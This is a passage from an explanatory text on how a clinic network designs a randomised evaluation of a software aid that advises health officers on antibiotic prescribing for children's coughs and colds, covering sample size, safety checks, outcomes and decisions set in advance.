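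With only 24 officers, comparing one half with the other would mostly measure differences in their habits. The network therefore has the software randomly display the advice or store it unseen at each visit, so that each officer works both with and without it. If the officers see eight such children a week each, eight weeks will give about 770 visits in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 7 percentage points. The analysis includes every visit where the software offered the advice, even if the officer ignored it, so the result already reflects any reluctance to use the aid.

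A weakness of this design is that officers may learn from the advice and prescribe fewer antibiotics at the other visits too. The managers therefore record prescribing for the two months before the aid arrives. If prescribing falls equally in both groups once the aid is in use, they will suspect learning, though a change of season or a new drug price could have the same effect.

The full set of outcomes is small enough for the network to manage.

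| Outcome | How the network measures it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for a cough or cold | Prescription records | Deciding whether to pay for the aid |
| Children not better after seven days | A phone call to each family | Checking that withholding antibiotics is safe |
| Malaria that officers miss | A rapid test for 300 patients with fever, before the aid arrives | Finding out whether there is anything to improve |
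| Dangerous advice | The physician reads 100 notes with the advice | Deciding whether to stop early |
| Use, speed and complaints | Software records and a short survey | Improving the aid |

The phone calls can detect only a large harm. If 4% of children in both groups are still ill after a week, the 95% interval for the difference will run from about 2 percentage points better to 2 points worse. The physician therefore also looks into every death and hospital admission that the clinics hear of. Finding no dangerous advice in 100 notes would be reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 3%.

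The malaria tests come first because their results may show that the network doesn't need to evaluate that part of the aid. If 60 of the 300 patients have malaria and the officers had already planned a test for 57 of them, better advice could add tests for only three more. If they had planned a test for only 40, a larger study of missed malaria would be worthwhile in the next rainy season.

The managers write down in advance how they will act on the results. Suppose the officers rate the aid 4.6 out of 5 and use it at three-quarters of visits, but prescribe antibiotics at 59% of visits with it and 60% without. The network may still buy the aid if it saves enough time to be worth the price, but it should not tell patients or funders that the aid has improved treatment. Suppose instead that the officers rate it 3.1 and complain about its long messages, but prescribing falls to 48% and the children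 recover just as well. The network should then keep the aid, ask the developer for shorter messages and measure prescribing again afterwards.
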